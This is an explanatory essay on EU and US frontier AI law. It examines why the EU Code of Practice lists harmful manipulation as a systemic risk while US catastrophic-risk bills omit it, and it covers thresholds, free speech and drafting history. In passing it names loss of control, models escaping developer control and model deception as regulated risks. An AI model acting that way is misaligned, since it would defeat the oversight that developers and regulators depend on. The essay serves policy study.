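# Manipulation as a systemic risk in EU AI law, and its absence from US frontier AI bills

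## The two bodies of law and their basic terms

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on the most powerful general AI models, the kind that underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A bill is also before the US Congress. All of these texts give the companies that build the models duties tied to a defined set of large-scale risks. The European and American sets overlap a good deal. Both include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, but only the European set includes the manipulation of people's beliefs and choices.

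The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale risks specific to what such models can do. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies comply, which names four risks that a company must always assess. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company would face the last of these if, for example, it found in testing that its new model could talk privately with millions of voters, work out what moves each of them, and shift enough votes to decide a close election without the voters noticing the attempt.

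The frontier AI bills in California, New York and Illinois do not include manipulation in their definitions of risk, and neither does the main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They cover "catastrophic risk", which they define as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from a single incident of a listed kind. A covertly swung election could fall outside this definition because it need not injure anyone or damage any property.

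The contrast concerns only what model developers must look for, since American law addresses AI and deception in other ways. Many states restrict fake recordings and images of candidates. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a proposal in Congress, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, that would prohibit digital impersonation. Such rules apply mainly to people who make or spread fakes, and they do not require developers to assess, before release, what their models could do to an electorate.

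### Which models the laws cover

The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. American drafters start from a very similar concept, the "foundation model." According to Fine in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, California's law defines this as a model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" when its training uses more than 10^26 computing operations.

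An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the thresholds count all the steps over the whole of training. (Some commentary gives the figure "per second", which would be a measure of a computer's speed and is a mistake.) Engineers commonly estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to correct the parameters afterwards. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

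CSET explains that in the EU, providers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations have transparency and copyright duties. Above 10^25, they must also meet safety and security duties, including assessing systemic risk. The US threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B falls between 10^25 and 10^26, so it is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law.

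EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk, though the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold on other evidence, such as its test results or number of users. In the American texts, the threshold is part of the definition, so regardless of its capabilities, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model.

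Lawmakers set thresholds by the amount of arithmetic used in training, rather than by what a model does, mostly because the count is available early. A developer has to plan and pay for computing time, so both the company and the regulator can know that a model will cross the threshold before anyone has tested it. More computing has also tended to produce more capable models, and a high threshold exempts small firms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* traces the 10^26 figure to a 2023 presidential executive order and estimates that five to eight companies come under California's rules for large developers. It also reports a concern that a firm might stay just below the threshold to avoid the duties.

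Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's abilities, and it becomes less accurate as better training methods make it possible to produce the same ability with fewer operations. The FRONTIER Act would require an official to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking such advances into account, but the U.S. House of Representatives text lets that official only increase them. If models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations gained dangerous abilities, the official could not lower the threshold to cover them. The AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold.

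The American texts also test for company size, so their heaviest duties fall on the richest firms, whereas the EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue floor. California defines large developers as those with annual gross revenues above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act has two upper tiers based on both revenue and spending on AI development over the preceding three years. Its "very large" developers have revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending.

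### The European instruments

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of this broad law concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Article 55, the most relevant part here, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). According to Fine, most breaches of the Act carry a penalty of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

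The Act also bans some manipulation directly, in a separate list of prohibited practices. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists harmful AI-based manipulation and deception first among nine such practices. That ban has been in effect since February 2025. It covers AI systems that people sell or use, whereas Article 55 covers what a model might make possible and so applies even to a company with no manipulative purpose or product.

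Article 55 gives companies little guidance on how to assess a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides that guidance. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter lists the four risks that every signatory must assess. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, which CSET considers a strong incentive. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral voiced support when the Code came out, while Meta announced that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and must show compliance another way.

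The Digital Services Act (DSA) predates the AI Act and governs online intermediaries, above all social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It has applied in full since February 2024. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes. Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but under the DSA the risk arises from how a service works and how people use it, while under the AI Act it arises from a model's capabilities. The two kinds of risk do not always overlap, since a chatbot's answers might never pass through a social network, and a social network can distort an election without an advanced model.

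### The American instruments

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law relies on disclosure by large developers. They must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million. Developers choose their own methods, but the law specifies the kind of risk the framework must address, and a developer could comply without writing anything about persuasion.

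New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The third state law is Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the framework and audit duties do not apply until 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The Act covers the familiar risks, which *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and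 Human Rights, 2026) summarises as mass casualties or property damage through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or a model's escape from its developer's control.

In December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three state laws in effect. Its effects extend beyond the state because a company is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for Californians. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws together a de facto national standard.

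Congress may replace that standard with a federal one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, largely shared the state laws' definitions of frontier model and catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. His office says it would set a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules.

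The bill has stronger enforcement provisions than the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Because these provisions all depend on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, an assessor could not fail a company for ignoring manipulation, and the Secretary could not suspend a model because of it.

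The same summary describes a clause that would bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its stated targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state duty to assess manipulation might survive because it would concern a different risk, though a court would probably have to decide that.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new provisions on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating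 a separate safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Free-speech law in the United States and Europe

A duty to prevent manipulation is close to a duty to control what a model tells people, so lawmakers in both the EU and the US must consider constitutional protections of speech, which differ between the two.

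The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech and lists no exceptions, so judges have worked out the limits. They first distinguish between content-based and content-neutral rules. A content-based rule applies to speech because of its topic or message. Most such rules fail strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, so that no less restrictive measure would do. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers at night, applies whatever the speaker says. Courts give these rules intermediate scrutiny and uphold many of them. To pass, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing a message and must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires.

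Some kinds of speech, including fraud, defamation, true threats and incitement to imminent lawless action, have little or no protection. Speech does not lose protection merely because it is false, as the Supreme Court made clear in 2012 in the case of a man who had lied about winning a military medal. Courts are also more lenient toward laws that require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its own products. Legislators rely on this leniency when they write transparency laws, but it is debatable how far it extends to a company's assessment of its own risks. It is also unsettled how far a model's output counts as protected speech, and whose speech it would be.

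Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 states, protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. The second paragraph of the same article allows restrictions for listed purposes, including public safety, the prevention of crime and the rights of others. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg checks whether a restriction has a clear basis in law, pursues one of those purposes, and is "necessary in a democratic society", which the court reads as requiring a pressing need and a proportionate response. It gives governments little room to restrict political speech.

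The EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU institutions, so the AI Act and the DSA must comply with it. Article 11 protects expression in wording close to the Convention's. Article 52 permits limits that have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and are proportionate to a recognised aim.

An American or a European court could strike down a rule that forbade chatbots to make false claims about a candidate in the month before an election, but the two would review it differently. An American court would treat the rule as content-based, because it depends on what the chatbot says and about whom, and would require the government to show that a milder measure, such as labels or rebuttals, would not work. A European court would probably accept protecting elections as a legitimate aim, then examine how precisely the law defines a false claim, who decides whether a claim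 is false, how quickly a company can appeal and how heavy the penalty is.

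## How EU law defines systemic risk and harmful manipulation

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk through general conditions. It does not specify which dangers meet those conditions, and it does not mention manipulation. The Code of Practice lists four dangers that meet them, including harmful manipulation. The EU's position on manipulation therefore depends on both the Act's binding but very general definition and the Code, which is more specific but voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

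### The conditions in Article 3(65)

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reprints the article. To count as systemic, a risk must meet four conditions:

1. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market, meaning the EU's single market.
3. That impact comes either from the models' reach or from harm, which has occurred or is "reasonably foreseeable", to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole.
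4. It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the firms that build products on a model and those that sell or use the products.

A covertly swung election would count as a negative effect on fundamental rights or on society as a whole, even if nobody was physically harmed. The definition also covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a company cannot wait for the harm to happen before it treats the risk as real.

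The market condition is harder to apply to an election. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, suggest it may stem from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the EU harmonise national rules to support the single market. If the condition refers only to commerce, much political manipulation would fall outside the definition, because lost trust in a vote has no obvious price. They prefer to treat the single market as a creation of law, defined partly by fundamental rights, so that serious damage to those rights is also damage to the market. They concede that the wording does not settle the matter. Their reading is probably better, though, because the definition lists harm to fundamental rights as a way of affecting the market, and a purely commercial reading would make those words nearly redundant.

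A model that was unusually good at exploiting lonely people could meet the value-chain condition, because every companion app that ran on it might inherit the ability. Hacker and colleagues call this vertical spread, and contrast it with the horizontal spread of harmful material among a platform's users, which the DSA addresses. An influence campaign might spread only horizontally, from one operator to millions of voters. It could still qualify, because the condition covers potential spread, and any firm with access to the same model could run a similar campaign.

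Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. Recital 110 lists examples of systemic risk: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, and the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Its summary of international work on AI risk also includes disinformation that endangers democratic values and human rights. The reference to false content is broad, because it applies even if no one spreads the falsehood deliberately or believes it.

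### How much a model must add to the danger

The word "specific" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever a more capable model appears. Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read the requirement that a risk be specific to these capabilities.

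The strictest would demand that the whole category of risk be peculiar to the most advanced models. Manipulation would fail this test, because people can run disinformation campaigns with older models, and cyberattacks would fail it for the same reason. The most lenient would require only that the risk come from some ability that the most advanced models have, such as writing fluent text, even if weaker models share it. Between the two lies a comparison of risk levels. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so one can write the increase as

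ΔR = (p₁ × s₁) − (p₀ × s₀)

where p₁ and s₁ are the probability and severity of the harm with the most advanced models, and p₀ and s₀ are the same quantities with less advanced ones. On this reading a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if ΔR is large.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the comparison of levels is the correct reading of current law, although they would have preferred a more open one. Recital 110 describes systemic risk as increasing with capability, which suggests that the risk is a matter of degree. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also treat high-impact capabilities as found only in the most advanced models, which rules out ordinary text generation.

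Suppose a hostile manipulation campaign had a 20 percent chance of tipping a close election with last year's best model and a 21 percent chance with this year's. The harm is equally severe in both cases, so ΔR is small and the risk might not count as systemic, even though a 21 percent chance would alarm any election authority. Hacker and colleagues object to the definition on these grounds. They argue that weaker models can also do damage on a large scale, and point to image models, well short of the frontier, that people have used to make fake sexual pictures of real women and girls. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model stops being systemically risky when a better one comes out, although its users and its dangers haven't changed.

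The chairs who led the drafting of the Code defend the narrower view. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the core component of the definition. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models. This concerns them because the chapter's duties are heavy and a regulator with a small staff would have to check compliance for every model in scope.

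Both sides have a point, but they are partly answering different questions. Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the choice of who bears the duties. The law could define systemic risk by the size of the harm, then state openly that only certain companies or models bear the duties, for reasons of cost and enforcement. The present definition combines the two, so a decision to spare small firms looks like a finding that their models are safe.

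The Code treats manipulation as a systemic risk, so companies that sign it largely avoid the question of whether manipulation qualifies. A company that has not signed could still argue that its model adds little to what older models make possible, and the wording of Article 3(65) gives that argument some support.

### From five types of risk to four specified ones

Appendix 1 of the Code's safety chapter turns the definition into a list of risks in four steps. Appendix 1.1 sets out five types of risk, matching the harms in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

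Appendix 1.2, on the nature of systemic risk, repeats the Act's conditions as essential characteristics and adds six contributing ones. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with a model's capabilities, grows with its reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate harm. Election manipulation fits several of these. A campaign in the last days before a vote can spread faster than any correction, authorities seldom rerun an election, and a small group could run the operation. Experiments are needed to show whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities.

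Appendix 1.3 groups sources of risk into what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the circumstances of its release. The first group includes the ability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", the second a tendency to use such abilities harmfully, and the third the number of users. An ability on this list is not in itself a risk. The drafters pointed out in the second draft that many of the same abilities have beneficial uses. A chatbot that helps people stop smoking, for example, needs to be able to persuade them.

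Appendix 1.4 then names the four specified systemic risks, which a signatory must take as given. The signatory must also compile a list of other candidates, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes as based on the five types in Appendix 1.1, and decide which of them are systemic. Discrimination, for instance, can enter an assessment only by this second route, and a company may conclude that it does not qualify. Some accounts of the final Code understate how much the list in Appendix 1.4 matters. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a briefing for a Brussels think tank, welcomes the removal of the ranked tiers of risk in earlier drafts and concludes that the final version does not distinguish between systemic risks. The final version no longer has a list labelled optional, but it still treats the four specified risks differently from the others.

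### The harmful manipulation entry

The entry in Appendix 1.4 is three sentences long. At its centre are risks from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs".

**Enabling.** As with Article 55 in general, the company itself need have no manipulative purpose.

**Strategic distortion.** The Code defines neither "strategic" nor "distortion". "Strategic" suggests a plan or purpose, which would exclude a model that gave voters the wrong polling date by mistake. The plan could presumably be the model's own, since the chapter's glossary defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, and does not require a human to have planned it. "Distortion" implies that improper interference has changed what people believe or do, but the entry contains no test of what is improper.

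The entry on harmful manipulation covers changes in either behaviour or beliefs. An operation that convinced millions of people that an honest election was rigged would fall within it even if none of them acted on the belief.

The distortion must target "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The Code does not specify how large a population must be. The category of high-stakes decision-makers covers operations against very few people, such as one in which a flattering, well-informed correspondent slowly wins over a defence minister. Using a chatbot to defraud one pensioner meets neither condition, so the entry does not cover it.

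The entry lists three means: persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. Only deception is defined, and only deception involves falsehood. An assessor can therefore apply the entry without deciding whether a message is true, but the entry also comes close to covering ordinary advocacy. A campaign that tailors accurate arguments to each reader uses two of the three means, so excluding it depends on the undefined word "distortion".

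**Undetectability.** The second sentence covers models that significantly enhance these means, "particularly" through multi-turn conversations and where people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. Because "particularly" adds emphasis rather than a condition, a chatbot that openly announced its political purpose could still qualify, although the case would be weaker. The phrase "significantly enhancing" implies a comparison with what was possible before, much like the comparison of risk levels under Article 3(65).

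According to the entry's last sentence, such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights", including through exploitation based on protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Because of the word "could", an assessor does not have to prove that any election was affected. The entry is also not limited to politics. A model that could persuade millions of people to take out ruinous loans would seem to meet the first two sentences.

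In cases of doubt, the chapter directs signatories to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition. This should resolve trivial cases, but it does not help much with serious ones that depend on what counts as distortion.

Although the entry is vague, it is neutral between opinions. It mentions no subject or viewpoint, and it would apply equally to an operation on behalf of a government and one against it.

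### The wider examples in Appendix 1.1

Appendix 1.1 is less carefully drafted. It follows the five types of risk with a long sentence of examples that companies are to draw on when they list candidate risks. The examples include risks to democratic processes, public mental health, privacy and the environment, and risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content".

This passage is the part of the Code most easily criticised as content control, because it identifies speech by what it contains, while the harmful manipulation entry describes a way of influencing people. Assessing the risk from false content requires someone to decide what is false, which on some subjects will be a political decision. Much false speech is also lawful in Europe, and "radicalising" has no settled definition. Officials who pressed a company hard on this passage could affect how its model answers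 questions about migration or vaccines, even if no legislature had passed a rule on either.

Two features of the text weaken the charge. The same sentence lists freedom of expression and information among the things at risk, so a company could equally consider the risk that its model refuses lawful political questions or slants its answers. The duty is also light, because companies only have to draw on the examples when deciding what might be a systemic risk, and each candidate must then meet the conditions in Article 3(65). False content would often fail to meet them, because weak and old models already produce it in quantity and the most advanced ones may add little. On that reasoning, a company could leave false content out of its full assessment.

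So the broadest language in the Code has the least force, though it still has some. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises the most advanced models, might reject the company's reasoning and could cite recital 110 in support. The passage's scope therefore depends on how officials choose to apply it, which is uncomfortable for a text that touches on speech.

### How the entry changed between drafts

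The manipulation entry went through four versions between 14 November 2024, when the European Commission published the first, and 10 July 2025, when it published the final Code. Manipulation was on the compulsory list in all four, but the content of the entry changed a good deal.

| Version | Core of the manipulation entry | Elections and democracy | False content |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Large-scale persuasion and manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory, as disinformation and misinformation |
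| Second | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Not named |
| Third, March 2025 | Targeted distortion of behaviour that causes significant harm | Optional | Optional |
| Final, July 2025 | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs | Compulsory, and also among the wider examples | Among the wider examples only |

The first version was the broadest. It covered persuasion as well as manipulation, and misinformation, which people often spread in good faith, as well as disinformation. Its examples included loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. A company would have had to judge the health of public debate in general, which no developer is equipped to do and few people would want it to.

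Hugging Face, which hosts a large platform for sharing AI models, objected to the entry on different grounds in *EU AI Act* (2024). It argued that persuasion and manipulation depend too much on context to be evaluated or reduced at the level of the model. A model that is harmless in a tutoring app may be dangerous in a network of fake accounts. Hugging Face also noted that the compulsory list resembled the risks that a few large developers had already chosen for their own safety policies. It feared that smaller firms and outside researchers would have to work with categories they had no part in choosing.

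In the second version, the drafters removed references to misinformation and trust in the media from the manipulation entry, added the word "harmful", and tied the entry to high-impact capabilities. They kept large-scale election interference and coordinated campaigns that distort public discourse. They also added an express exception for lawful freedom of expression to a separate entry on illegal discrimination. The manipulation entry bears more directly on political speech, but it had no such exception in that version and has none in the final Code.

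CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the next version to 11 March 2025. This version shifted the focus from public debate to individual decisions. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described the risk that a model would distort people's behaviour so that they took a decision they would not otherwise have taken, causing significant harm on a large scale. This wording is close to the AI Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques, and the draft referred to the Commission's guidelines on that ban. The entry mentioned large-scale fraud but not elections, and it did not cover belief.

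The third version covered a narrow subject but set a strict standard of proof. Its rule of thumb was that the risk existed unless a company could rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that its model would enable a product to use the banned techniques. It is hard to see how any fluent chatbot could have met that standard.

In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face asked the drafters to move manipulation to the optional list, at least until a review in two years. It saw no convincing evidence that the performance of the best models played a major part in misinformation on platforms. It added that the draft let developers define "harmful" and "manipulation", although their commercial interests might conflict with public health. Torchio and Goodger report that industry, and foreign firms in particular, opposed strict measures on risk, and that representatives of the US administration tried to influence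 the discussions.

Civil-society groups wanted more risks on the compulsory list. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected that discrimination and privacy had become optional even though recital 110 mentions both. CDT argued that the drafters had read "specific to high-impact capabilities" too strictly and had ignored the effect of scale. It also disputed that such harms are unrelated to capability, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

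The final version restored beliefs and democratic processes to the manipulation entry and dropped fraud and the severe standard of proof. Two successive drafts had weakened the entry, and the final version partly reversed this when the lobbying was most intense. Torchio and Goodger find that the drafters made significant concessions in the last months, which may be true of the Code as a whole but not of this entry.

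### Why the drafters kept the list short

Some of the drafters' reasons come from the Act. They explained in the third draft that they had focused the compulsory list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered other risks serious but better handled by other parts of the AI Act or by other laws, including the DSA and the EU's data-protection and competition rules for digital firms. Law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports a related argument that the firms that build the final products should answer for violations of rights, because a model's developer cannot know all the ways others will use it.

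The drafters also had practical reasons. In the second draft, they favoured risks that major international frameworks already recognised, that a developer could meaningfully assess, and that researchers had shown some way of assessing. They later removed these criteria from the text because they might change. They also wanted to avoid committing to the wrong list while much about the technology was uncertain, and preferred to let companies add risks later.

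CDT disputed the argument that other laws already cover these risks. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the models inside them. A product can contain a very risky model and still fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The provider of a high-risk product must address only the risks it can reduce through product design or by supplying technical information, and it may be unable to change the underlying model. The DSA's duties to assess risk apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so they do not cover a company that develops a model but runs no such service.

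The reply is convincing on elections. *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), by the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of European pro-democracy groups, examines the AI Act's election provision, which treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election or people's votes, but not if it merely helps organise a campaign. A general chatbot has no such intended purpose, even if someone could use it very effectively for political targeting. Intent is also difficult to prove for a product with many uses. Without the manipulation entry in the Code, the danger could go unregulated at every stage, which is a good reason for the drafters to have made an exception to their preference for relying on other laws.

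If CDT is right about the gaps, the case for leaving out discrimination is weaker than the drafters suggested. It still differs from the case for leaving out manipulation, because European courts and equality bodies have applied discrimination law for decades, while no comparable law or institutions exist for large-scale political manipulation using a general-purpose model.

### Whether the definition is precise enough

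Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, doubts that companies can apply these definitions. He contrasts the Act with financial regulation, where the term "systemic risk" originated. In finance, it means a failure that spreads from one institution to others, as in 2008, and regulators have past crises to study. The Act applies the term to diffuse effects on society that have barely begun to appear. In Carey's view, the law builds the uncertainty about these effects into its own rules instead of reducing it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or exceed the best so far. This definition does not identify the harm that the law is supposed to prevent, and any threshold drawn from past models is out of date when the next one arrives.

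Carey sees two further consequences. Companies gain much of the power to decide what systemic risk means, because they have the expertise and carry out the assessments. He expects them to favour risks they can quantify. The Act also focuses on models and pays too little attention to the products in which the harm occurs.

Carey was writing about the drafts, and his account only partly fits the final entry on manipulation. He cites the demotion of fundamental rights in the third draft as a sign that measurable risks were crowding out the rest, but manipulation stayed on the compulsory list throughout, even though it is probably the hardest of the four specified risks to measure. Products are also less neglected than he suggests. The final chapter calls on companies to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may integrate a model. This matters for manipulation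 because a chatbot's influence over someone may depend on whether the product remembers past conversations or has access to personal data.

His point about delegation is harder to answer. A signatory must assess manipulation, but it has to define "distortion" itself, and a company with a popular and persuasive product has reason to define it narrowly. Hugging Face made the same complaint in arguing for a shorter list. The two critics want very different things from the Code, so the fault they agree on is probably real.

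The European Partnership for Democracy objects above all that the entry is abstract. It welcomes the reference to democratic processes but wants the Code to name concrete threats: synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting, fabricated news about candidates, forged election records, and the gradual erosion of civic discourse. It proposes a separate risk category for civic discourse and electoral processes, on the model of the DSA. (It also states that the Code mentions risks to democracy only in Appendix 1.4, which overlooks the examples in Appendix 1.1, although those carry little weight.)

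More detail would help a company design a test, because engineers can answer a question such as "Could this model produce thousands of convincing calls that give the wrong polling date?" But the proposals differ in how much political judgement they require. Checking an official record is enough to expose a false polling date or a forged results sheet. Deciding whether a story about a candidate is fabricated can be much harder, and people who disagree about politics will also disagree about whether civic discourse is eroding. The organisation also recommends that models prioritise verified, non-partisan sources in civic uses, which would require somebody to certify the sources. The Commission could answer much of the criticism by adding only the threats that can be checked against an official record.

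## What the EU code requires of AI companies on manipulation

The Code never defines "distortion", but it is much more exact about what a company must do about the risk. Its safety and security chapter has ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures, which cover a model from its first assessment until after its release. A company must take the same steps for manipulation as for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

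Before releasing a chatbot model in the EU, a company must write a framework that explains how it will assess systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Officials can then check whether the company follows the framework.

### Scenarios, tests and estimates

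Commitment 2 covers identifying risks. Since manipulation is already on the compulsory list, the company begins by writing scenarios of how the model could lead to the harm. The European Commission's text lets the company decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. One scenario might be a foreign agency running 5,000 fake accounts, each holding long private conversations with undecided voters in the two weeks before a close election.

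The tests must fit the chosen scenario. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who would misuse it, and must give it the tools it would have in use. If the foreign agency could supply the model with voter profiles and a memory of earlier conversations, the testers should too. A test that asked the model for a single persuasive paragraph would probably understate the danger.

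For the analysis under Commitment 3, the company gathers background evidence, such as records of past influence operations, then tests the model and works out how its abilities could lead to harm. The Code's examples of test methods range from sets of questions to simulations and "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what people can do without it. Google DeepMind (2026) has published a method for testing manipulation. Its researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign each person to a group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model tries to steer them, explicitly in one and not in the other. They then measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. They track how well the manipulation works and how often the model attempts it.

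Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The company may do without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The second exemption requires benchmark scores for the specific risk, so a company without a manipulation benchmark should not be able to use it.

The analysis ends with an estimate of the harm's probability and severity. The estimate does not have to be a number, and one of the Code's examples is the word "moderate". If the procedure stopped there, a company could dismiss the risk of manipulation with a vague judgement.

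### The requirement for measurable tiers

Measure 4.1 requires a company to define risk tiers for every systemic risk it identifies. These tiers are levels of model capability that the company will use to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A company may use another kind of criterion where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks. Manipulation is one of those four, so a company must define tiers for it even if it is hard to measure.

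A tier for manipulation could use the results of an experiment like Google DeepMind's. Suppose the company asks people how strongly they support a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a ten-minute conversation with the model. A control group reads a leaflet instead. The model's effect is

E = (a₁ − a₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

where a₀ and a₁ are average support before and after the conversation, and c₀ and c₁ are the same averages for the leaflet group. The company might start its first tier at E = 5 and its second at E = 15. If the model scores 12, it has reached the first tier and not the second.

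The Code also requires a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for later improvements to the model. If the uncertainty in this experiment were 4 points either way, the true effect could be as high as 16, and a careful company would treat the second tier as reached. The company must also state in its framework which safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. When a model passes the top tier, the company must define a new one above it.

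Companies still have to use a lot of judgement because the Code doesn't set the tiers. A company could start its first tier at E = 40 and never come near it, but it would have to justify that figure in its framework, and the AI Office could ask why a shift of 39 points in a close election was acceptable. The company has to commit to its tiers before it sees the results, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the product. E also counts honest persuasion, which is a problem for any measure of this type.

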